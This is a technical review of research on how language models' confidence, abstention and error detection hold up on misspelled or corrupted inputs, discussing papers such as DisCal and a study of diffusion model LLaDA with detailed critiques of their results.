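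How readable a text looks is a poor guide to whether a model can use it. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that few words become identical when their letters are scrambled. Those that do, like "form" and "from", tend to differ so much in meaning that context makes the right one obvious. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) garbled translation instructions until people could hardly read them. Models sometimes asked for clarification but frequently produced valid translations. The names of the languages and the sentence to translate were intact, so the models could presumably guess the rest. Rejecting every garbled prompt would have blocked usable requests.

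When damaged text is recoverable, repairing it is often better than being unsure of it or rejecting it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several remedies on classification tasks and found that having the model itself clean up the damaged instruction worked best by far, especially when it did so repeatedly.

Some methods train on noisy text without teaching the model to reject it. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) uses instructions with 25% of the words deleted, shuffled or replaced. The paper notes that replacing words may or may not change an instruction's core meaning. This is a problem for any training method that must sort damaged examples into readable and unreadable.

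Keeping the original labels on noisy copies avoids that sorting. Expected log loss is lowest when confidence equals the chance of being right, so in principle the same training should produce high confidence on a mild typo and something near the overall mix of labels on gibberish. In practice, a large network can memorize its training examples and stay overconfident. It would also learn to use any cues that survive the damage. If confidence should only predict accuracy, a good guess from those cues should get high confidence. But Gupta and colleagues want the model to detect that a shuffled sentence isn't a sentence, which requires the entropy penalty or the invalid class.

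### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

Training can also change a model's confidence and make it seem more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested text classifiers against automated attacks, which search for small changes to a text that make the model answer wrongly. Many of these attacks use changes in the model's confidence to guide the search. If confidence is nearly 100% whatever the text, the search has almost nothing to guide it and often fails, even though the model is still vulnerable.

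On film reviews, one attack cut the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 88.96% to 17.82%. Raina and colleagues used a very low temperature to push the model's confidence towards 100%. Accuracy under the same attack then appeared to be 54.35%, even though temperature doesn't change the model's answers. When they corrected the temperature during the test, accuracy fell back to 17.82%. Some training methods designed to improve robustness produced the same extreme confidence by accident. With one of them, accuracy under attack was 56.54% before the correction and 18.36% after it.

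Raising the training temperature to 200 gave a smaller but real improvement. With the test temperature corrected, accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points, depending on the attack, and fell by one point on clean reviews.

Random typing errors can't create this illusion because they aren't found by a search. But input reduction is also a search guided by gradients, so part of the increase from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD might come from the search working less well on the retrained model. Testing the retrained model on short fragments found with the original model, using questions outside the training set, would show whether retraining really changes the answers.

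### Generative models and missing information

Generative models don't need an extra label to reject a question, since they can write that they can't answer it. A probability threshold may not help much with these models, particularly if they reason before answering. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, six of the eight models had confidence at or near 100% at every level of corruption when they reasoned step by step.

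Training for reasoning can also make models less likely to decline to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics, rewarding only right answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting a key fact or the question, or by adding an ambiguity or contradiction. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares training with and without the unanswerable problems.

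| Model | Declined, unanswerable mathematics | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

In this test, the three larger models declined unanswerable mathematics problems written by people, so they had learned more than the style of the synthetic ones. The smallest model needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems to decline reliably.

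The result on factual questions is less convincing than it looks, because every factual question in the test was unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematics. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

The reward also encourages the model to decline hard problems. Suppose the model estimates that a problem has probability q of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability a if it were answerable. The expected reward is q for declining and (1 − q)a for answering, so declining is better when q is above a/(1 + a). This threshold is 44% for a problem the model would solve 80% of the time, but only 17% for one it would solve 20% of the time.

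Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, use a finer scale. If a problem asks how far a car travels in three hours but omits the speed, a model can respond in five ways:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ask for the speed | 1.0 |
| Answer "three times the speed" | 0.6 |
| Decline to answer | 0.3 |
| Assume a speed and say so | −0.3 |
| Invent a speed without saying so | −1.0 |

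After this training, Qwen3-8B's average behaviour score on unanswerable problems from another research group was 51.50, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 91.50%. The corresponding results were 45.74 and 88.02% after training that rewarded only "I don't know", and 8.84 and 93.85% after ordinary training on answerable problems. Declining to answer appeared early in training, and asking questions increased more gradually.

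Other work rewards related skills. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline to answer and then correctly explain what is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for ending its reasoning soon after it first detects missing information.

None of these four projects trains on scrambled or misspelled text. Tong and colleagues deliberately created logical gaps rather than corrupting text at random, and the questions in *Abstain-R1* are clearly worded. A model trained this way might well notice that typos have destroyed a number it needs, but it might also treat the damaged number as correct and calculate with it.

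### Whether the training holds on new kinds of noise

Evidence from related problems is mixed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained Llama to decline questions that had led it to one kind of false answer. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that led to another kind. When trained on the second kind instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that same kind. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that abstention transfers poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken it.

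Liu and colleagues trained models to state better-calibrated confidence when some of the passages supplied with a question were unhelpful or contradictory. They made the training passages artificially, but the improvement carried over to passages from a real search system. When passages disagreed, the training could lower a model's stated confidence without correcting its answer, so it improved calibration more than accuracy. All the passages were readable, so the study did not test heavily corrupted text.

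*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) comes closer to corrupted text. It trained detectors to decide when a model that reads text in images should abstain, then tested them on four new sets of altered images. One type of detector made better decisions on the altered images than on the originals in six of the eight pairings of model and image set, and another type did so in seven. This is good evidence that the detectors transfer, though abstaining may have been the right choice more often on the altered images.

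### Asking about the damaged part

A model can also keep the parts it recognized and request clarification of only the rest. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that does this for speech. They ran a speech recognizer on noisy and clean recordings of the same words, then trained a small network to predict, from the noisy version, where the clean one would change the transcript. The network therefore learns where a repeat would help and ignores errors that a repeat wouldn't fix, such as confusing two words that sound the same.

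When the network flags a stretch of speech, the system prompts the speaker to repeat what they said between two clearly recognized words. A language model then corrects only that stretch of the transcript. This reduced word errors by up to 24%.

The recognizer's own uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output, was a much weaker guide to errors in one set of meetings. With the detectors set so that 70% of the tokens they flagged were real errors, the trained network found 32.5% of all the errors and entropy found 4.0%. On recordings of dinner parties from another collection, entropy did slightly better than the network, at 11.0% compared with 10.0%. Parashar and colleagues trained a separate network for each collection, so these figures don't show how well a network would detect errors in recordings with an unfamiliar kind of noise.

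The same method could work for typed text, with a chatbot asking the user to retype one unreadable word. Training examples would be easy to make, because adding noise to a clean message produces a damaged copy to pair with the original.

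## Judging answers by repeated sampling or by internal states

A model that misinterprets a misspelled problem may still have very high confidence in its final answer. Researchers have looked for better ways to detect such mistakes without retraining the model. They can sample several answers and check whether they agree, or train a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each token) to predict whether the answer is correct.

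### Five answers instead of one

*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with one character altered in 30% of the words and the numbers left intact, as in "What is 15 diided by 3?" On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 59.1% and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 9.7% to 35.8%. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 95.4% on the clean problems and 94.9% on the noisy ones. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals those sums, so it fell by about half a point while accuracy fell by about 27 points.

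The way they measured confidence probably explains much of this. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the final answer only. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its reasoning usually contains that answer already, so the last few tokens are little more than a copy. A mistake early in the reasoning needn't lower their probability. To find out whether the reasoning is shaky, one has to run it again, which is what the method they propose, DisCal, does:

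1. Have the model answer the noisy question five times, with some randomness. The first answer is the one the user gets.
2. Find the share of the five that each distinct answer received. S is the largest share, and H is the entropy of the shares.
3. Compute C, the token confidence of the first answer.
4. Multiply C by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on H and S:

confidence = C × σ(w_H × H + w_S × S + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

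One of the paper's examples is a question about dice with typos such as "numbre" and "htan". The right answer is 25%. The model was sampled five times and answered 25%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 25%, so S is 0.6, H is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673, and C is 0.9995. With the untrained weights (w_H = −1, w_S = 1 and b = 0), the sum inside σ is −0.073 and confidence is 0.48. Training changed the weights to −3.11, 1.21 and 0.90, which lowers confidence to 0.39.

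Five answers can agree or disagree in only seven patterns, so the multiplier has only seven possible values:

| How the five answers split | S | H | Multiplier, untrained | Multiplier, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
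| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| All different | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Training spreads the values out but keeps them in the same order, so it improves calibration much more than ranking. For DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.125 with the untrained weights to 0.049 with the trained ones, while AUROC rose only from 0.843 to 0.849. The trained multiplier never exceeds 0.89, so DisCal can't give any answer more than 89% confidence, even when all five samples agree.

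The formula doesn't check whether most of the samples support the first answer. If the first run produces 100% and the other four produce 25%, the multiplier is 0.58, the same as if the first answer belonged to the majority. Only C could then distinguish the two cases, and C is usually close to 1. Using the share of samples that match the first answer would avoid this.

### Results by model and dataset

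The table compares token confidence with DisCal and with simple agreement, where confidence is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. SVAMP contains easy arithmetic problems and AIME contains hard competition problems. All the questions have typos in 30% of words.

| Problems | Model | ECE, token confidence | ECE, DisCal | AUROC, token confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DisCal |
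|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Skywork-7B | 0.247 | 0.052 | 0.662 | 0.762 | 0.813 |
| SVAMP | GLM-Z1-9B | 0.163 | 0.074 | 0.470 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| SVAMP | DeepSeek-7B | 0.267 | 0.052 | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.825 |
| SVAMP | DeepSeek-14B | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.818 |
| GSM8K | Skywork-7B | 0.337 | 0.059 | 0.604 | 0.795 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K | GLM-Z1-9B | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.519 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
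| GSM8K | DeepSeek-7B | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.577 | 0.812 | 0.849 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-14B | 0.275 | 0.108 | 0.588 | 0.783 | 0.831 |
| AIME | Skywork-7B | 0.445 | 0.061 | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.906 |
| AIME | GLM-Z1-9B | 0.439 | 0.068 | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.899 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-7B | 0.472 | 0.080 | 0.685 | 0.744 | 0.890 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-14B | 0.456 | 0.080 | 0.618 | 0.806 | 0.894 |

GLM-Z1-9B is the exception. On SVAMP and GSM8K, agreement ranked its answers slightly better than DisCal did, as did self-critique, in which the model reviews its answer and states a confidence. A measure based on the average entropy of all the tokens it wrote also had a lower ECE than DisCal on GSM8K, at 0.065. The differences in AUROC are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so they may not mean much. A plausible reason for them is that DisCal multiplies by the model's token confidence, which ranked its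 answers to these problems at about chance.

Token confidence contributes little even for other models. When Zhang and colleagues left this term, C, out of the formula for Skywork-7B, AUROC fell only from 0.824 to 0.816 on GSM8K and from 0.906 to 0.898 on AIME. The ranking depends almost entirely on whether the samples agree, so a similar method should work on commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

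The advantage over simple agreement on AIME is suspiciously large, however. Agreement is the same quantity as S, and adding H only separates patterns with the same S, such as five answers split 3-2 and five split 3-1-1. That could hardly raise AUROC from 0.682 to 0.898. A difference in scoring seems a more likely explanation. The agreement baseline is scored on whether the most common answer is right, whereas DisCal is scored on the first answer. The baseline also discards runs that yield no answer, so if only one of five long attempts finishes, its answer gets 100% confidence.

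The semantic entropy baseline also looks unfairly weak. It is designed to group answers that mean the same thing, but here it grouped numbers by the similarity of their text embeddings. Two different numbers can easily have similar embeddings, so the method could count a disagreement as agreement.

The baselines don't include temperature scaling or the noise-adjusted version of it from *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration*, although two people worked on both papers. Fitting T on the same noisy training problems might have removed much of the ECE. But rescaling DeepSeek-7B's token confidence wouldn't have improved its poor ranking of answers, so the gains in AUROC are better evidence for DisCal than the gains in ECE.

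### How much noise the test covers

Zhang and colleagues trained the three weights once, on DeepSeek-7B's answers to GSM8K training problems, and used them for every model and dataset. That is good evidence that the weights transfer to new problems and similar models. But the training and test problems had the same kind of noise, made by deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping single characters. The paper's only evidence on real typing errors is one example, the dice question.

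Before correction, ECE on GSM8K depended heavily on the type of typo. It was 0.15 with swapped letters, 0.18 with deleted letters, 0.49 with inserted characters and 0.56 with substituted characters. Insertions and substitutions could introduce digits and symbols, as in "Ja3es" for "James", which may make words harder to recover. DisCal brought ECE to between 0.10 and 0.13 for all four types, so it made little difference to calibration on swapped letters. It still improved the ranking of answers to those questions, raising AUROC from 0.59 to 0.87.

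An appendix covers noise levels of 10%, 20% and 30%, but reports only how far DisCal lowered average confidence. The reduction was 0.19 to 0.27 on SVAMP, 0.22 to 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.48 to 0.54 on AIME, and it generally grew with noise on the two easier sets. The paper presents this as successful calibration at every level. But a larger reduction is better only if accuracy fell correspondingly, and the appendix gives neither ECE nor AUROC for the lower levels.

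The mean entropy of the five answers rose with noise, from 0.24 at the 10% level to 0.42 at the 30% level on GSM8K, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on AIME. But ambiguous wording can also make the answers disagree. In one example, the only visible typo is "Jsh" for "Josh", yet the five runs produced four different profits from renovating and selling a house. They disagreed about whether a 150% increase applied to the purchase price or to the total investment, which would be just as unclear with the name spelled correctly. Responding to both causes is an advantage when judging an answer, because it doesn't matter to the user whether bad spelling or ambiguous wording led to a mistake.

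### A diffusion model that stays certain

As Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, a diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens where the answer will go and replaces them over many steps. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once. It typically keeps the predictions with the highest probability and leaves the rest masked. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the middle.

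*Unsure but Certain*, published in August 2026, tested how reliable the confidence of such models remains under noise. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, each recorded at the step when the model filled in that token. The main test ran LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 400 GSM8K problems, both in their original form and with characters transposed at a noise level of 15%.

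| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

With noise, LLaDA's confidence fell by 0.6 points and its accuracy by almost 19. On the noisy problems, its mean confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. LLaDA was already overconfident by about 43 points on clean text, so noise didn't create most of the overconfidence.

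Some of the lost accuracy may also be an artefact of altered numbers. The paper's limitations section describes the numbers as intact, but its ablations show that transposition altered them in 54% of the problems. If "48" becomes "84", a model that correctly solves the problem it received is marked wrong, and its high confidence is reasonable. The ranking problem doesn't depend on these cases, because AUROC was 0.550 on the other 46% of problems, where every number stayed intact.

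Temperature scaling cut ECE on the noisy problems from 0.610 to 0.133. AUROC stayed at 0.575 because the scaling changed the confidence scores without reordering them. The fitted temperature was at the upper limit of the range searched, so a wider search would probably have reduced ECE further. On clean text, the same correction reduced ECE to 0.015.

The paper also tried consistency training, which adjusts a model so that its predictions on a noisy prompt match those of the original model on the clean copy. This raised accuracy from 0.370 to 0.490 on a set of 100 noisy problems, but only from 0.372 to 0.405 on the main set, which is less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise. The paper's claim that the method recovers most of that loss therefore looks too strong. ECE fell only slightly, from 0.610 to 0.581, as expected, because the training copies the model's behaviour on clean text,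 where its confidence was 98.8%. AUROC rose to 0.637, but with 400 problems a change of this size could be due to chance.

### Why detecting noise doesn't identify wrong answers

A simple classifier trained on LLaDA's hidden states distinguished clean prompts from noisy ones with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But a detector of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.533 when used to predict which answers to the noisy problems were wrong.

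If every question in a test is noisy, a perfect noise detector gives all of them the same score. That score can't rank the answers, but it is well calibrated if it matches the average accuracy on noisy questions, which was about 37%. In the experiment, the detector had the lowest ECE of any method, 0.012.

A noise detector would be a little more useful on a mixture of clean and noisy questions, because LLaDA is right more often on the clean ones. LLaDA's accuracy is 0.560 on clean questions and 0.373 on noisy ones, so with equal numbers of each, a perfect noise detector would predict whether LLaDA is right with an AUROC of about 0.59.

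*Unsure but Certain* gives a different reason for the noise detector's failure: its score depends only on the question, so it can't reorder the possible answers. But AUROC compares answers to different questions, and such a score can rank those if it reflects how hard each question is. In the paper's own results, a classifier trained to predict correctness from the prompt's hidden states alone, before LLaDA had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.647. The noise detector fails because it measures whether a question is damaged, not whether the damage led to a mistake.

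The researchers also tried feeding the detector's output back into the model, using a training penalty on confident mistakes in prompts flagged as noisy and a decoding rule that filled in suspect tokens later. Neither method reliably improved the ranking beyond what consistency training had achieved.

### Silent repair

According to the paper, LLaDA stays certain even though its hidden states reflect the damage because it silently repairs the prompt. It turns the damaged text into a coherent problem, which may not be the original one, and solves that. Its confidence then reflects whether the solution is internally consistent rather than whether it answers the user's question.

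To test this, the researchers took the noisy prompts that LLaDA had answered wrongly and asked it to rewrite each one as a clean problem, then solve the rewritten version. They did the same with LLaMA 3 8B, a model of similar size that writes from left to right, but the LLaMA results below cover only errors with at least 90% confidence.

| | LLaDA | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers recovered in the rewrite | 73.8% | 68.7% |
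| Solving the rewrite gave the right answer | 23.3% | 22.6% |
| Solving the rewrite gave the same wrong answer | 27.2% | 26.9% |

The third row fits silent repair best. If LLaDA had settled on a wrong version of the problem the first time, writing that version out and solving it should produce the same wrong answer. This happened in only about a quarter of cases. In roughly half, the second answer was also wrong but different from the first. The paper attributes these different answers to errors that build up over the two steps, which is possible, but they don't support silent repair.

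The two models rewrote the problems about equally well, so repair can't explain the difference between them. LLaDA's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 98.3%, and LLaMA's was 88.7%.

Agreement with ten further sampled answers separated LLaDA's right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.842. If LLaDA misread a problem the same way every time, it should keep giving the same wrong answer, and agreement would not indicate correctness. Silent repair probably explains some confident mistakes, but many others seem to come from unstable reasoning.

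Repeated sampling is least likely to catch mistakes that come from taking corrupted text as correct. If a typo changes a number and all five runs use the wrong number, the answers will agree and all be wrong.

### Better rankings and what they cost

As an alternative to sampling, *Unsure but Certain* uses a readout that estimates the probability that an answer is right from LLaDA's hidden states. The readout averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one of the model's middle or later layers, then applies a logistic regression trained on 200 noisy problems with known answers. This leaves LLaDA unchanged and doesn't require it to generate more answers.

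The table compares the methods on the same 400 noisy problems.

| Method | Extra answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's own confidence | 0 | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | 0.575 | 0.133 |
| Hidden-state readout | 0 | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 1 | 0.711 | 0.394 |
| Readout and one extra answer | 1 | 0.754 | 0.181 |
| Agreement with two extra answers | 2 | 0.771 | 0.286 |
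| Agreement with ten extra answers | 10 | 0.842 | 0.117 |

Agreement with even one extra answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readout did. The score in that case is whether the two answers match, and an AUROC of 0.711 means that a match was about 42 percentage points more common when the original answer was right. ECE is poor with one extra answer because every match counts as 100% confidence, but one could correct that afterwards. Adding the readout to one extra answer helped, but with three or more extra answers, agreement alone did better than the combination.

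Extra samples can also improve the answer itself. Drawing ten extra samples from LLaDA and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 0.372 to 0.415.

Answering only the half of the noisy problems that the readout scored highest would give an error rate of 49.5%, compared with 57.5% when choosing by LLaDA's own confidence. That is a real improvement, but the error rate is still very high. The paper presents the readout mainly as evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness that is lost in the output probabilities. Part of that information is about the question. When trained on clean and noisy problems together, the readout reached 0.720, compared with 0.647 from the prompt alone.

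The readout finds likely mistakes but doesn't provide a way to correct them. When the researchers pushed LLaDA's hidden states during generation in the direction the readout associates with right answers, accuracy stayed the same.

Repeated sampling is particularly slow for diffusion models because each answer takes many steps, and people use these models largely for their speed. Vazhentsev and colleagues propose using the model's intermediate drafts instead. At every step, their method fills all the masked positions with their most likely tokens and compares the result with the finished answer. If early drafts already mean the same as the finished answer, that suggests low uncertainty. Combining this comparison with an estimate of the answer's likelihood performed nearly as well as the best sampling methods, with up to 100 times less extra computation. They tested it on clean text. On noisy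 text, a model that repairs the prompt at the first step might produce consistent drafts of a wrong answer.

With left-to-right models, varying the question can make each sample more informative. Cox and colleagues took six answers from GPT-3.5 to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The spread of the answers' meanings predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790 when all six came from the same wording, and 0.849 when each came from a different paraphrase. For a misspelled question, one could ask the model to write several corrected versions and answer each one. That might show when the text supports more than one reading, although none of these studies has tried it.

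### Where the readout fails

The readout, trained separately for each task, improved the ranking on five of eleven tasks under noise. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with LLaDA's own confidence.

| Task | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | +0.215 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +0.105 |
| SciQ (science) | +0.098 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +0.090 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | +0.082 |
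| PIQA (physical common sense) | −0.007 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | −0.007 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | −0.017 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | −0.022 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | −0.034 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.070 |

The readout failed mostly on datasets that test common sense, but it also failed on OpenBookQA, which is closer to the science sets where it worked, so subject matter doesn't fully explain the failures. On CommonsenseQA, the readout did better than LLaDA's confidence in cross-validation on the training questions but worse on the test questions. It may have learned quirks of the dataset rather than a general sign of correctness.

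The readout carries over to new noise better than to new tasks. It was trained on clean and transposed GSM8K text, then tested without further changes. It raised AUROC by 0.126 when the errors were keyboard slips and by 0.108 when they were inserted characters. The gain was 0.035 with deleted words, which could be chance, and 0.021 on ARC-Challenge. Results also depended on the random draw of typos. Over four draws, the readout always helped on ARC-Challenge but made the ranking worse once on GSM8K.

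### Comparison with left-to-right models

The researchers ran the same GSM8K test on a second diffusion model, DREAM, and on two left-to-right models. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers with confidence above 95%.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy | Confident errors, clean | Confident errors, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 | 100% | 99.2% |
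| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 77.8% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Noise lowered DREAM's confidence rather than leaving it near its maximum. Its share of confident errors fell from 78% to 18%, so it clearly became less confident in many wrong answers. But its AUROC under noise was close to chance, so its confidence in right answers must have fallen about as much.

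The share of confident errors also makes LLaMA look far better calibrated than it was. Its ECE on noisy problems was 0.576, not much lower than LLaDA's 0.610. LLaMA's mean confidence was about 89%, but its accuracy was 31.5%. It had at least 90% confidence in about a third of its mistakes, but very few reached the 95% cutoff.

The results in *Unsure but Certain* don't support its conclusion that noise damages diffusion models' ranking of answers more than autoregressive models'. LLaMA lost 0.113 of AUROC and LLaDA 0.091, while DREAM and Qwen lost very little. On average, the diffusion models were 0.068 behind the autoregressive models on clean text and 0.063 behind on noisy text, so they ranked answers worse under noise mainly because they already did so on clean text. The readout also raised LLaMA's AUROC on noisy problems from 0.628 to 0.721, so diffusion models aren't the only ones that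 lose information about correctness.

### Stated and internal confidence on damaged images

A model's stated confidence can omit information that its token probabilities contain. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small models to identify food in photographs with blur, compression, poor lighting and other damage. The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged between 87% and 90% in each of the 19 conditions, and usually separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as chance. The mean token probability of the same answers separated them with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions.

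Those high scores are based on few mistakes. The score for undamaged photographs depends on a single wrong answer, since each condition had 100 photographs and accuracy on the undamaged ones was 99%. Strong glare is a better test because it caused 13 errors. In that condition, token probability scored 0.91 and stated confidence scored 0.69.

In very low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by only 6. The AUROC of token probability dropped to 0.62, with an interval that includes chance.

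Temperature scaling made calibration worse in this condition, raising the ECE of stated confidence from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous attributes this to rescaling a nearly constant signal, but the direction of the correction matters more. On clean images, the model stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time, so the fitted T was 0.5, which raises confidence. On photographs too dark to recognise, the same T raised stated confidence from 87% to about 98%.

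Ferdous recommends checking the quality of an image before giving it to the model. A noise detector like the one trained on LLaDA's hidden states could do the same for text. It could be used to decide which questions need a correction fitted on noisy text, or are worth the extra computation of sampling several answers, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.
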